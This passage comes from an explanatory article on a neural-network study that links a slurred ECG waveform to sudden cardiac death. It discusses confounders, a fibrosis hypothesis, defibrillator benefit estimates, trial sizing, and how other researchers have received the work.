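Equipment is another possible explanation. Electrocardiographs filter out rapid changes to reduce noise, and a stronger filter makes any wave smoother. If the wards with the sickest patients used different machines or settings, their recordings could look slurred in many leads at once. The network's results in other countries and on non-arrhythmic deaths make this explanation less likely, but they test the network's score, not the slur. Researchers could check by comparing slurred and normal recordings from the same machine with the same settings.

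### A possible cause in scarred heart muscle

The team hypothesizes that diffuse scarring, or fibrosis, breaks up the electrical signal as it crosses the heart muscle. The last part of the muscle would then activate late and unevenly, which would slur the end of the wave and could also start an arrhythmia. Scientific American reports that MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse fibrosis, but no biopsies have confirmed the link. Doctors usually order a heart MRI because they already suspect a problem, so the evidence would be stronger if low-risk patients scanned for the same reasons had less fibrosis.

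The team also interprets the similar results across leads as a sign of a process throughout the heart muscle. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the leads overlap. The six leads from the arms and legs contain only two independent measurements (aVL, for example, equals lead I minus half of lead II), so even a local fault would show up in several leads.

A reviewer asked the team to label the hypothesis as speculative, and they revised the text to emphasise that it was. Confirming the mechanism could help doctors decide whether to treat the underlying disease as well as implant a defibrillator.

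### Would defibrillators help these patients?

High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected. The comparison is difficult because doctors give defibrillators to people they are worried about. Outside the high-risk group, patients with a defibrillator were more likely to die suddenly than those without. A reviewer found this suspicious, and the team attributed it to doctors recognising dangers that the network did not detect.

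To correct for this, the analysis estimates how a defibrillator and a high-risk electrocardiogram are each related to death, and measures how far mortality among people with both differs from what those two relationships predict. This works only if doctors' choices distort the comparison in the same way in high-risk and low-risk patients. For people with a low ejection fraction, the same method gives an estimate close to that of randomised trials, which supports its use.

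The published article calls for randomised trials. If defibrillators reduce the yearly rate of sudden death from 7.0% to 3.2%, a trial that follows patients for a year would need about 520 people in each group, with and without a defibrillator, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reduction is only half as large, it would need about 2,450 per group. Even with the larger reduction, about 26 people would need an implant to prevent one sudden death in the first year, so the trial would also have to count complications and deaths from all causes.

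A follow-up phase has begun, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026). Clinicians will notify people with high-risk recordings and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. The results will be easier to interpret if some low-risk people wear the patch too, because closer monitoring finds more arrhythmias in any group.

### Reception since June

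Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, praised the study in a commentary in *Nature* as an example of deep learning moving from prediction to discovery. Dockrill describes Lai as not involved in the study, but *Scientific American* reports that he was one of its peer reviewers. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest centre at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and had no part in the work, told *Scientific American* that much more research is needed before doctors can use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

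Chugh's own group had already built a similar model. For *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*, Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 1,827 recordings from people in and around Portland, Oregon, who later died suddenly, and tested it on 714 cases from California. UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (May 2026) announced models that use electrocardiograms and health records. This work supports the idea that electrocardiograms contain signs of future cardiac arrest, but it doesn't test whether the slur is one of them.

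As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the slur or a detailed criticism of it. Other researchers can't easily rerun the network, because the team has not released its weights. This disappointed a reviewer, and Obermeyer explained that it was unclear how European privacy law would apply to a model trained on patient data. The slur is much easier to test, because anyone can calculate the two measures from an ordinary electrocardiogram, and the Taiwanese recordings are openly available for research.
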